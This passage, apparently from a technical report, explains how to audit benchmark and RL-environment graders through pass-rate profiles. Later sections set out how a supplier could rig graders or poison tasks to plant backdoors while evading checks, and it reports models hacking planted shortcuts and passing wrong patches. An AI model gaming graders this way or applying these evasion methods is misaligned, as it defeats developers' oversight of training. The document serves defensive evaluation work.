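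A tester can run the same experiment on a flagged task. If the strong model does better with a short answer, the tester should read the long answers that failed. If they contain the right result, the grader is at fault. If their reasoning went wrong, the task may be fine, and the tester should rerun the panel with a prompt that suits all its models.

### More than one ability

All the checks so far rank the models in a single order. A multidimensional item response model drops that assumption by giving each model several abilities. With two, the chance of passing is

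P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, and a₁ and a₂ measure how much the task depends on each. Suppose θ₁ is reasoning and θ₂ is safe behaviour. A model with θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 1 looks weak on a panel ranked by reasoning, and one with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1 looks strong. On a task with a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1.5 and b = 0, the "weak" model passes 82% of the time and the "strong" one 18%. A single scale would give this task a negative discrimination, but it rises normally with the ability it measures.

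*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, fits such a model to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The program had no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main abilities, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. It predicted 79% of held-out results correctly, against 70% for a simpler rule that assumed a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark.

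One of the 16 benchmarks, WMDP, covers dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It counts a refusal or a wrong answer as the desired result, so models that reason better score lower (the correlation with general reasoning was −0.89). A large part of WMDP would look broken if checked against a panel of models ranked by reasoning, although the scoring works as its designers intended.

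Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, published in November, take another approach. The Rasch model and the usual two-parameter model, which requires a positive discrimination, force every question to rank the models in the same order. Luo and colleagues instead place models and questions on a two-dimensional map and subtract the distance between them:

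P = σ(θ + β − distance)

Here β is how easy the question is. If β = 1, a weak model (θ = 0) at a distance of 0.5 from the question passes 62% of the time, and a strong model (θ = 1) at a distance of 2.5 passes 38% of the time. Nobody has to name the skills in advance to build the map, and questions that favour the same models end up close together.

The map, fitted to 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, showed differences between models that total scores hide. A version of Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 questions correctly and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 3,239, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of the two was right. Whichever model a tester treated as stronger, more than a thousand questions would look inverted because only the other model answered them correctly.

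Some of the groups on the map had little to do with skill. On Web of Lies, a set of 250 yes-or-no puzzles from the same collection, one model got all 122 puzzles whose answer was "yes" right and all 128 others wrong, and another model did the opposite. That is what one would expect if the first always answered "yes" and the second always answered "no". A weak model with this habit would beat a good one on about half the puzzles without solving any. Rewriting a puzzle so that its answer flips exposes the habit.

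How a benchmark reads answers also matters. In a separate test on 18 models, questions with the same correct answer grouped together more strongly when the evaluator scored option letters than when it scored the option text, even though the prompt was the same. If an inversion disappears when the evaluator scores the text, that is a sign that the scoring needs attention.

These models can explain away real faults as well as harmless anomalies. For instance, the program could treat "suits this faulty grading script" as another ability. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) objects that researchers usually name such abilities after seeing the results, so the data could not have refuted them. It recommends specifying in advance which questions should measure which skill. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does a simple version of this for two benchmarks, comparing a Rasch model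 that gives each language model one shared ability with one that gives it a separate ability for each benchmark. If the second fits no better, there is little reason to rank the language models separately on each benchmark.

A panel of three to five models is too small for any of this. The tester can still sort the tasks by skill, rank the models within each skill using other tasks, and look for tasks where lower-ranked models beat higher-ranked ones. This is cruder, but it would prevent the mistake with WMDP.

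### Reading attempts from both ends of the panel

Once quick tests have removed the tasks with an obvious innocent cause, someone has to read the models' attempts at the rest. How long this takes depends on the quality of the flags. If a reader spends ten minutes on each attempt and reads four per task, the 307 flags from the well-separated models take about 205 hours, and the 1,865 flags from the closer pair take about 1,240 hours. Running the weaker panel again is better than spending that much time reading.

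The order of review matters when there isn't time to check every flagged task. Tasks that share a grading script should be reviewed together, because one repair may fix them all. After grouping them, it makes sense to start with the largest gaps that remained after fresh attempts. For a training collection, tasks that models sometimes pass should come before tasks that no model passes, because a model learns nothing from those under GRPO.

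When a weak model passes a task more often than a strong one, the most useful attempts to read are the weak model's passes and the strong model's failures. The reader should decide whether each attempt does what the task description asks before looking at the grader's verdict.

| The weak model's passes are | The strong model's failures are | Likely explanation | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
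| correct | wrong | The task is sound and suits the weak model | Admit |
| correct | correct | The grader is too strict | Repair |
| wrong | correct | The answer key is wrong | Repair |
| wrong | wrong | The grader is too lax | Repair |

Attempts from the rest of the panel help confirm the explanation. If the grader is too strict, the strong model's few passes should share the detail that its failures lack. The table also works for a task that every model passes or none does, but one of its two columns will be empty, and the reader may need to write a correct or incorrect solution to fill it.

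A right answer may have come from a leak, so it can be hard to tell whether a pass was legitimate. Sediqin and colleagues check whether each value in the answer came from the output of a command the agent ran, came from a file or the prompt, or was typed in by hand. A value that the agent typed without computing it deserves a closer look, unless the task allows a direct answer. The method misses invented numbers that the agent put into a script and then printed, because those numbers look computed.

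In their results, only 19 of 84 recorded passes on the professional tasks, and 42% of 180 on Terminal-Bench, met all four requirements: the grader reproduced the score, the answer had a traceable origin, the agent made no serious false claim about its work, and the result was the same over five runs. Most of the other passes were not cheating. On Terminal-Bench, they usually fell short because the result changed between runs. A reviewer should therefore record why a pass looks doubtful instead of just counting doubtful passes.

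### Repair, drop or admit

A repair can break a good grader. The research on hardening terminal tasks used three checks before accepting a change to a grader. A reviewer confirmed that the change didn't alter what the task asks for, the new grader had to accept solutions already known to be good, and a model that had seen neither the reference solution nor the grader had to solve the task again. In one comparison on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, 93% of Claude Opus 5's honest attempts passed with the original graders, compared with 94% after repairs that had passed these checks and 83% after repairs made without them. The repairs made without checks blocked more cheating, so a tester who looked only at cheating would have preferred them.

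The panel should then run again on the repaired task. If the inversion remains, the repair missed the cause or the task had more than one.

Dropping a task makes sense when the description is too vague to repair, when nobody can tell which answer is right, or when repairing the task would take more work than writing a new one. Forty minutes of reading is usually less work than writing a replacement, but a long repair may not be.

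Anyone who admits a flagged task should record the reason with the attempts. Otherwise the task will come up again at the next check and someone will have to reread it. The saved attempts are also useful when someone changes a grader, since running the new version on them shows which verdicts changed.

The tester should repeat the check as models improve, in addition to any audits during training. A new model may solve a task that no earlier model passed, which shows that the task was merely hard, or it may fail an old task in a way that reveals that the grader is too strict. It may also trigger a weakness in a grader that earlier models never did. Replacing the strongest model in the panel changes the ranking, so the tester should run the old and new models together on some of the tasks before comparing new flags with old ones.

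Dropping every flagged task without review saves work in a large collection. In the example with the closer models, this would remove 1,865 tasks, of which 1,615 were sound. The share of flawed tasks would fall only from 5% to 3.1%, because half of the flawed tasks never showed an inversion. With the well-separated models, it would remove 57 sound tasks and lower the share to 2.6%, which may be a worthwhile tradeoff for training data.

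The sound tasks lost in this way are a biased sample. They include tasks that the strong model refuses, tasks in skills where it is behind, and whole benchmarks such as WMDP whose scores are supposed to fall as reasoning improves. A model trained on the remaining tasks gets less practice at the things it does badly. A benchmark trimmed in this way will mostly agree with the tester's initial ranking, even if that ranking was wrong. Ai2 also warns that someone could use the estimates that identify the most informative safety questions to remove those questions, leaving a weaker test that an unsafe model could pass.

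## Can pass rates expose a grader rigged on purpose?

The checks described so far assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. Whether an accidental flaw, such as a forgotten test case, shows up in the pass rates is a matter of luck, but someone who rigs a grader can choose the flaw and try it on the same models beforehand. Pass rates should catch crude rigging, but careful rigging will probably get past them. Nobody seems to have published a test of pass-rate profiles against deliberately rigged graders, so how often careful rigging would succeed is unknown.

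### Who could rig a grader

Developers buy environments, download them from public collections and build them in-house. Some also sell training as a service to customers who bring their own environments.

| Who | What they control | What they may know about the check |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier | The task, the workspace and the grader | The buyer's pass-rate targets, perhaps the panel |
| A contributor to a public collection | A few tasks among thousands | The rules that the collection publishes |
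| An insider | Any grader, even after the check | Everything |
| A customer of a training service | The tasks and graders, but not the training algorithm | Whatever the service documents |

Someone might rig a grader so that training rewards some behaviour without anyone noticing. The behaviour could be commercial, such as recommending one company's software, or dangerous, such as answering harmful requests when a certain phrase appears. A supplier could also rig a grader to make a task seem harder. If a buyer pays only for tasks with pass rates below 30%, a grader that rejects some correct work can bring an easy task under the limit.

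The attack is cheap where customers write the graders. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) used Tinker, a commercial training service, to train gpt-oss-20b with a grader whose rewards rose with the harmfulness of the answer. They put the cost at as little as $20. The model's harmfulness score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.25 to 79.2.

A developer who buys environments gets the reward rule from an outsider, who could rig it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO essentially robust to poisoned preference data because a fixed rule computes the reward and no outsider supplies the labels, but that argument works only if the developer wrote the rule.

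An environment can be unsafe even if its grader isn't rigged. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a way for the supplier of a robotics simulator to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on, without changing or even seeing the rewards. Checking the grader would not reveal this kind of backdoor.

### The profiles of four rigged graders

Suppose a weak, a middle and a strong model solve a task in 20%, 50% and 80% of their attempts. The table gives their true pass rates under a sound grader and four rigged ones.

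| Grader | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Also accepts 95% of wrong work | 96% | 97.5% | 99% |
| Accepts only a chosen wrong answer, which half of all wrong attempts give | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Also accepts any attempt that shows an unrelated behaviour, which 2% of attempts do | 21.6% | 51% | 80.4% |
| Also accepts any attempt that contains a rare trigger, which 0.1% of attempts do | 20.1% | 50.1% | 80.0% |

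A grader that passes nearly everything is easy to catch, because an upper limit on the pass rate removes it and the do-nothing script may pass it too. A saboteur also gains little from such a grader, since under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass.

A grader that accepts only a wrong answer produces an inversion, as an accidentally wrong answer key does. A more careful saboteur might pick a wrong answer that appears in only one of every twenty wrong attempts. The pass rates would then be 4%, 2.5% and 1%, so the task would look too hard. The reference solution fails in either case, unless the saboteur makes the grader accept it too.

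Rigging a grader to reward an unrelated behaviour is much harder to detect. It adds (1 − s) × u to the pass rate, where s is again the share of attempts that solve the task and u is the share of otherwise failing attempts that show the behaviour. With u at 2%, the weak model's pass rate rises by 1.6 points. Detecting a difference that small 80% of the time takes about 10,000 attempts with the rigged grader and another 10,000 with a clean one, and a buyer has no clean grader to compare against.

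If the grader gives partial credit, a saboteur can also reward a behaviour without changing any pass/fail verdict. Suppose six of ten attempts are correct. Five of them get 0.8, and the sixth, which also shows the behaviour, gets 1. The four failures get 0. With a pass mark of 0.5, the recorded pass rate is six out of ten, which is correct. But GRPO gives the attempt with the behaviour an advantage of +1.21 and the other correct ones +0.73, so training favours the behaviour. Recording the raw rewards as well as the passes would show the difference.

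The rare trigger leaves the profile of a sound task, like task 5 in the first section.

### How often ordinary attempts set off a trigger

If a share t of attempts sets off the rigged branch, the chance that n attempts include at least one such case is

1 − (1 − t)^n

If three models each attempt every task ten times, they make 30 attempts per task and 6,000 across a batch of 200 tasks that share a grader.

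| Share of attempts that set off the branch | Chance in 30 attempts | Chance in 6,000 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | nearly 100% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 99.8% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 45% | about 30,000 |

Setting off the branch isn't enough to detect it. If this gives the weak model one extra pass, the profile changes from 2, 5 and 8 passes to 3, 5 and 8. A model with a true pass rate of 20% gets three or more passes in ten attempts 32% of the time, so the extra pass wouldn't look suspicious. Someone has to read the attempt that set off the branch and notice that it shouldn't have passed.

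The same event affects training much more strongly. If one attempt in a group of eight passes through the rigged branch and the others fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If the other seven pass honestly, the model learns nothing from the trigger. A saboteur would therefore prefer hard tasks, but not ones the panel never passes, because many buyers discard those.

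A rare trigger also gives the saboteur less influence over training. In a run with 40 attempts at each of 200 tasks, a trigger that fires on 0.1% of attempts would fire about eight times, which may be too few to teach the model anything.

Accidental holes in real graders give some idea of how often a rigged one might pass wrong work. Rajan used language models to check 1,344 passing patches from five of the strongest models on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and they judged 12 wrong (0.9%). In a set of 873 patches that had passed their tests and then served as training data for another model, they judged 60 wrong (6.9%). Both percentages are shares of passing patches, not of all attempts. A hole designed to go unnoticed would presumably let through fewer ordinary attempts than these did.

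Pass rates barely reveal such holes, even with far more models than a normal panel has. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and it got wrong patches past the tests for 28 of them. Across 134 public submissions, models passed those 28 tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of that gap reflects which tasks the attacker could pass at all. The gap was no longer significant when compared with random sets of tasks that the attacker could pass (p = 0.09), and it became significant (p = 0.014) only when Rajan combined three runs of the attacker.

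### What the poisoning experiments found

Guo, Shi and colleagues (*Backdoors in RLVR*, 2026) poisoned the training tasks but left the grader unchanged. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which graders check answers by rule. Each poisoned prompt added a harmful request to an ordinary math, science or programming problem, and a model that refused got no reward. About 200 such prompts were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of dataset size.

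The backdoor had almost no effect on ordinary performance. Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.0% on general benchmarks after training on the poisoned mathematics set and 64.7% after clean training. When the trigger was present, the poisoned model gave harmful answers 67% of the time, compared with 16% for the cleanly trained model. The reward curves of the two training runs looked alike.

The normal reward curve isn't surprising, because 200 poisoned tasks make up 2% of a set of 10,000. Even if the model went from failing all of them to passing all of them, the average reward would rise by only two points. This is good evidence that watching the overall reward won't reveal an attack of this size. It is weaker evidence about pass rates on individual tasks, because Guo and colleagues didn't report any panel's results on the poisoned prompts. The experiment also doesn't directly test rigged graders, since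 its grader was sound.

A panel of reference models might have shown a sign of the rigging. Because a refusal forfeits the reward, cautious models would fail tasks that more compliant models pass. If the cautious models are also the stronger ones, the pass rates would be inverted, with weaker models passing more often. A tester who follows the usual advice to leave refusals out of the pass rate would miss this sign, so a refusal on a supposed mathematics problem is a good reason to read the prompt. Reading the prompts would probably have exposed the rigging here, since the researchers acknowledge that their prompts need lengthy instructions, which makes them easier to spot.

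Their method of choosing prompts is more worrying for anyone who relies on pass rates. They ran Llama 3 models of several sizes on the candidate prompts and kept those whose results varied most between attempts. For pass-or-fail results, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate, so it is largest when p is 50%. Filters for training difficulty also select for high variation. This selection raised the share of harmful answers on one benchmark from 43% to 59%, so it made the poison more effective while also making it look like good training material.

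Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied attacks on the supply chain of AI agents. They considered an attacker who sells training data, one who publishes a base model, and one who controls a web page or tool that an agent uses while a developer records its work for training. Each attack taught the agent to leak user data when a trigger appeared. They poisoned recorded examples rather than graders, but they also measured whether the agent's task success would reveal the attack, and found that it stayed close to that of cleanly trained agents.

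Further training with a sound grader didn't remove the backdoor. On τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, three rounds of GRPO on clean tasks raised the agent's success rate from 35% to 45%. The backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% before. The grader checked only whether the agent finished the task, and the agent could still finish while leaking data.

Success rates do fall when the planted behaviour interferes with the task. In another test, the trigger made the agent leave for the attacker's website. The attack worked 69% of the time, and task success dropped to 5%. A saboteur who understands this will choose a behaviour compatible with the task.

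Filtering out some of the poisoned examples may not be enough either. Boisvert and colleagues tried four screening models, and the best caught about 69% of the 1,242 poisoned web examples. It missed more than 350, and as few as 225 had an effect in their experiments. If a supplier needs 200 rigged tasks and expects a pass-rate filter to remove half, it can submit 400.

### An attacker who knows the panel

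A supplier can run public models as easily as a buyer can. The 2,225 runs on terminal tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) cost about $2,500, or $1.12 each. At that price, a supplier could test a task beforehand on three models, with ten attempts each, for about $34.

The supplier can use the reference models' pass rates to adjust a rigged task until it looks normal. Suppose the grader also passes 10% of failing attempts, and the supplier makes the problem itself harder. If the three models solve it in 11%, 44% and 78% of their attempts, their pass rates are 20%, 50% and 80%, the same as for a sound task. But 44% of the weak model's passes now come through the rigged branch, compared with 3% of the strong model's. A reviewer who reads three of the weak model's passes, picked at random, has an 83% chance of seeing at least one that came through the rigged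 branch.

The saboteur can't adjust away the floor, which shows up in a very weak model's pass rate, as it does with any lax grader. If such a model fails all of 300 attempts, u is below about 1% for that model (at 95% confidence). If it fails all of 30, u could still be as high as about 10%. The weak model's results don't show how often a stronger model would trigger the branch, though.

Keeping the panel secret, or changing it every few months, helps if the saboteur has adjusted a task to particular models. A developer can also use unreleased versions of its own model, which a supplier can't run. But the prompts that Guo and colleagues chose using Llama models also worked on Qwen and Mistral models, so an attacker doesn't need to know exactly which model will be trained. Secrecy also doesn't help detect a trigger that no panel produces.

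Pooling all tasks from one supplier makes small effects visible. With 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, every model makes 2,000 attempts. If the honest solve rates are 20% and 80% and the grader also passes 10% of failing attempts, the gap between the weak and the strong model shrinks from 60 points to 54. The standard error of that gap is about 1.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The tester still needs comparable tasks from other sources to know that 60 is normal, and collections often differ in difficulty by more than six points. Contributors can also spread their tasks over several accounts, in which case grouping the tasks by shared grading code makes more sense.

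An insider can replace the grader after the panel has finished. Storing a fingerprint of the grader's code with the results, and checking the code against it before training starts, reveals the change. A grader could also behave differently under conditions that hold only in training, such as thousands of calls in a row, so the panel test should use the same machines and settings as the training run.

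### What passing attempts have in common

Comparing the content of passing and failing attempts is much more sensitive than comparing pass rates. Suppose 1% of attempts use a particular phrase, command or software library, and the rigged grader passes all of them. In 6,000 attempts with an average pass rate of 50%, about 60 would use it. About 30 of those would normally pass, but all 60 do. The chance of this happening by luck is about one in a billion billion, even though the total pass rate has risen by only half a percentage point.

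If the feature appears in 0.1% of attempts, there are only six cases. All six would pass by luck one time in 64, which isn't convincing when the search covers many features. With 100,000 candidate features and the Bonferroni correction, a feature needs 21 passes out of 21 to stand out, which requires about 21,000 attempts. The tester should also compare pass rates separately for each model, because strong models pass more often and have their own habits.

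Many features correlate with passing for legitimate reasons. For example, attempts that run the tests before submitting probably succeed more often. To check whether the grader rewards a suspicious feature directly, an evaluator can add it to a failing attempt, change nothing else and run the grader again. If the attempt now passes, the grader is rewarding the feature itself. This needs no new model runs.

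The method works only for features that someone can list. In their audits, Zarov and colleagues searched for specific signs, such as commands that read the grader's files, feedback that resembled the reference answer and scripts that went through the test data. None of these signs would reveal a grader that rewards a subtle slant in the content of an answer.

The search should also continue during training, because the rigged branch becomes easier to see as the model learns to use it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the developers of an open-weight model had agents try to cheat in the environments before training, then audited attempts throughout the run. When they confirmed a hack, they set its reward to zero and recalculated the values for the rest of the group. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts, not counting any the audits missed.

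### Testing the grader with answers of known quality

A tester doesn't have to wait for a model to produce the suspicious answer. The defence that Huang and colleagues propose sends the grader answers that are known to be bad, mixed with the ones from the model in training. In each group of 24 answers, 6 come from a model that they had trained to be harmful. They then calculate

δ = average reward of the planted answers − average reward of the others

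If δ is zero or more, the defence treats the grader as harmful and reverses the sign of the rewards for that group. In the main experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the harmfulness score after training was 28.6 without the defence and 6.8 with it, which was about the same as before training. The defence missed fewer than 10% of the groups that the harmful grader had scored.

It also raised many false alarms early on, flagging up to 75% of the groups with a sound grader. At that stage the model failed almost every ordinary task, so the planted answers and the model's own answers all scored zero, which made δ zero. These false alarms did little damage, because reversing the sign of a group of zeros changes nothing.

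The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the defence but can't tell which answers are planted. The attacker guesses that they are the ones the harmful grader scores highest, and changes the highest rewards to zero. Suppose the grader gives the 6 planted answers 8 points each and the other 18 one point each. Setting the top six rewards to zero makes δ equal to −1, and the attack goes unnoticed. But if the trained model has written two very harmful answers of its own, worth 9 points each, those two are among the six set to zero. Two planted answers then keep their 8 points, δ is +1.8 and the defence works.

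At best, the attacker got about 30% of the groups past the check, and the trained model became no more harmful. Setting the highest rewards to zero also removes rewards from the behaviour that the attacker wants to teach. The test used one attack strategy on small models, and another strategy might do better.

The defence works only if you know which behaviour to look for. It worked because the planted answers were harmful in roughly the way the rigged grader rewarded. Six harmful answers would not help detect a grader that favours one company's software.

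Rajan tested the graders of 40 scientific tasks in a less targeted way, by damaging the reference outputs. He scaled the numbers, added noise or shuffled rows, which gave 780 wrong outputs. The graders of five tasks accepted some of them. An agent had earlier been given an hour per task to get past the grader. It completed its attempts on four of those five tasks and failed each time, so the two methods find different faults. Testing with damaged outputs would also miss a rare trigger unless one of the outputs happened to contain it.

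Reading the grader's code can reveal a trigger if the grader is a short test file. In Rajan's attacks on Terminal-Bench 4.1, only an attacker that had seen the tests got past any graders, and it did so on 2 of 62 tasks. Reading doesn't help much if the grader is a language model, because a reader can't tell from its weights which answers it will favor.

### An experiment that could measure this

To test this properly, researchers would need to rig a copy of each task in a sound set, run a panel of reference models on both versions, and count how many sound and rigged tasks the usual rules flag. Two sets of environments with planted hacks already contain most of what this test needs.

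Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in 21 text-based games. In some games a hidden file contains the solution, and in others the source code has an exploitable bug. The software around the game records every use of a planted shortcut, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether a model cheated. Each of twelve models played every game 15 times, in five series of three. Depending on the model, 8.5% to 28.5% of the series included a hack. In a separate experiment, models generally hacked more as the games got harder.

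The results suggest that planted shortcuts can distort a profile of pass rates. Among games with a hidden solution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 73% of those it played without hacking, and Grok 4.1 Fast won 66%. But Grok hacked in 56% of its series and Sonnet in 2%. If the models hacked and won every game in those series, Grok's total win rate would be 85% and Sonnet's 74%, reversing their order. These rates are upper limits, because a series of three games counts as hacked even if only one game was.

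The later Terminal Bench version is closer to real training tasks. Its script works on any task in a common format. It adds a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, with a note telling agents not to explore it, and records every access. With no extra warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of its runs and GLM-5.2 in 44.9%. The 2,225 recorded runs are public, so a researcher could start by comparing the pass rates of runs that opened the files with those of runs that didn't.

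Both projects plant a leak and leave the grader's checks unchanged, so someone would still have to write the rigged graders. The experiment would take 13,350 runs, with three models each making ten attempts at five versions of 89 tasks (one sound version and one for each of the four designs above). At $1.12 per run, it would cost about $15,000. For each design, it would estimate the share of rigged tasks that the rules catch, to within about 10 percentage points. In a second round, a team that knows the panel could adjust the rigged tasks first.

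The results would depend heavily on how tempting the planted shortcut is. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports hacking rates between 20.8% and 76.1% for seven agents. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their Terminal Bench models on other tests, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench's tasks but on at most 2% of those in EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking. An experiment with one kind of trigger would therefore reveal little about the others, so it makes sense to vary how often the trigger is set off, from shortcuts that most attempts take to ones that almost none do.
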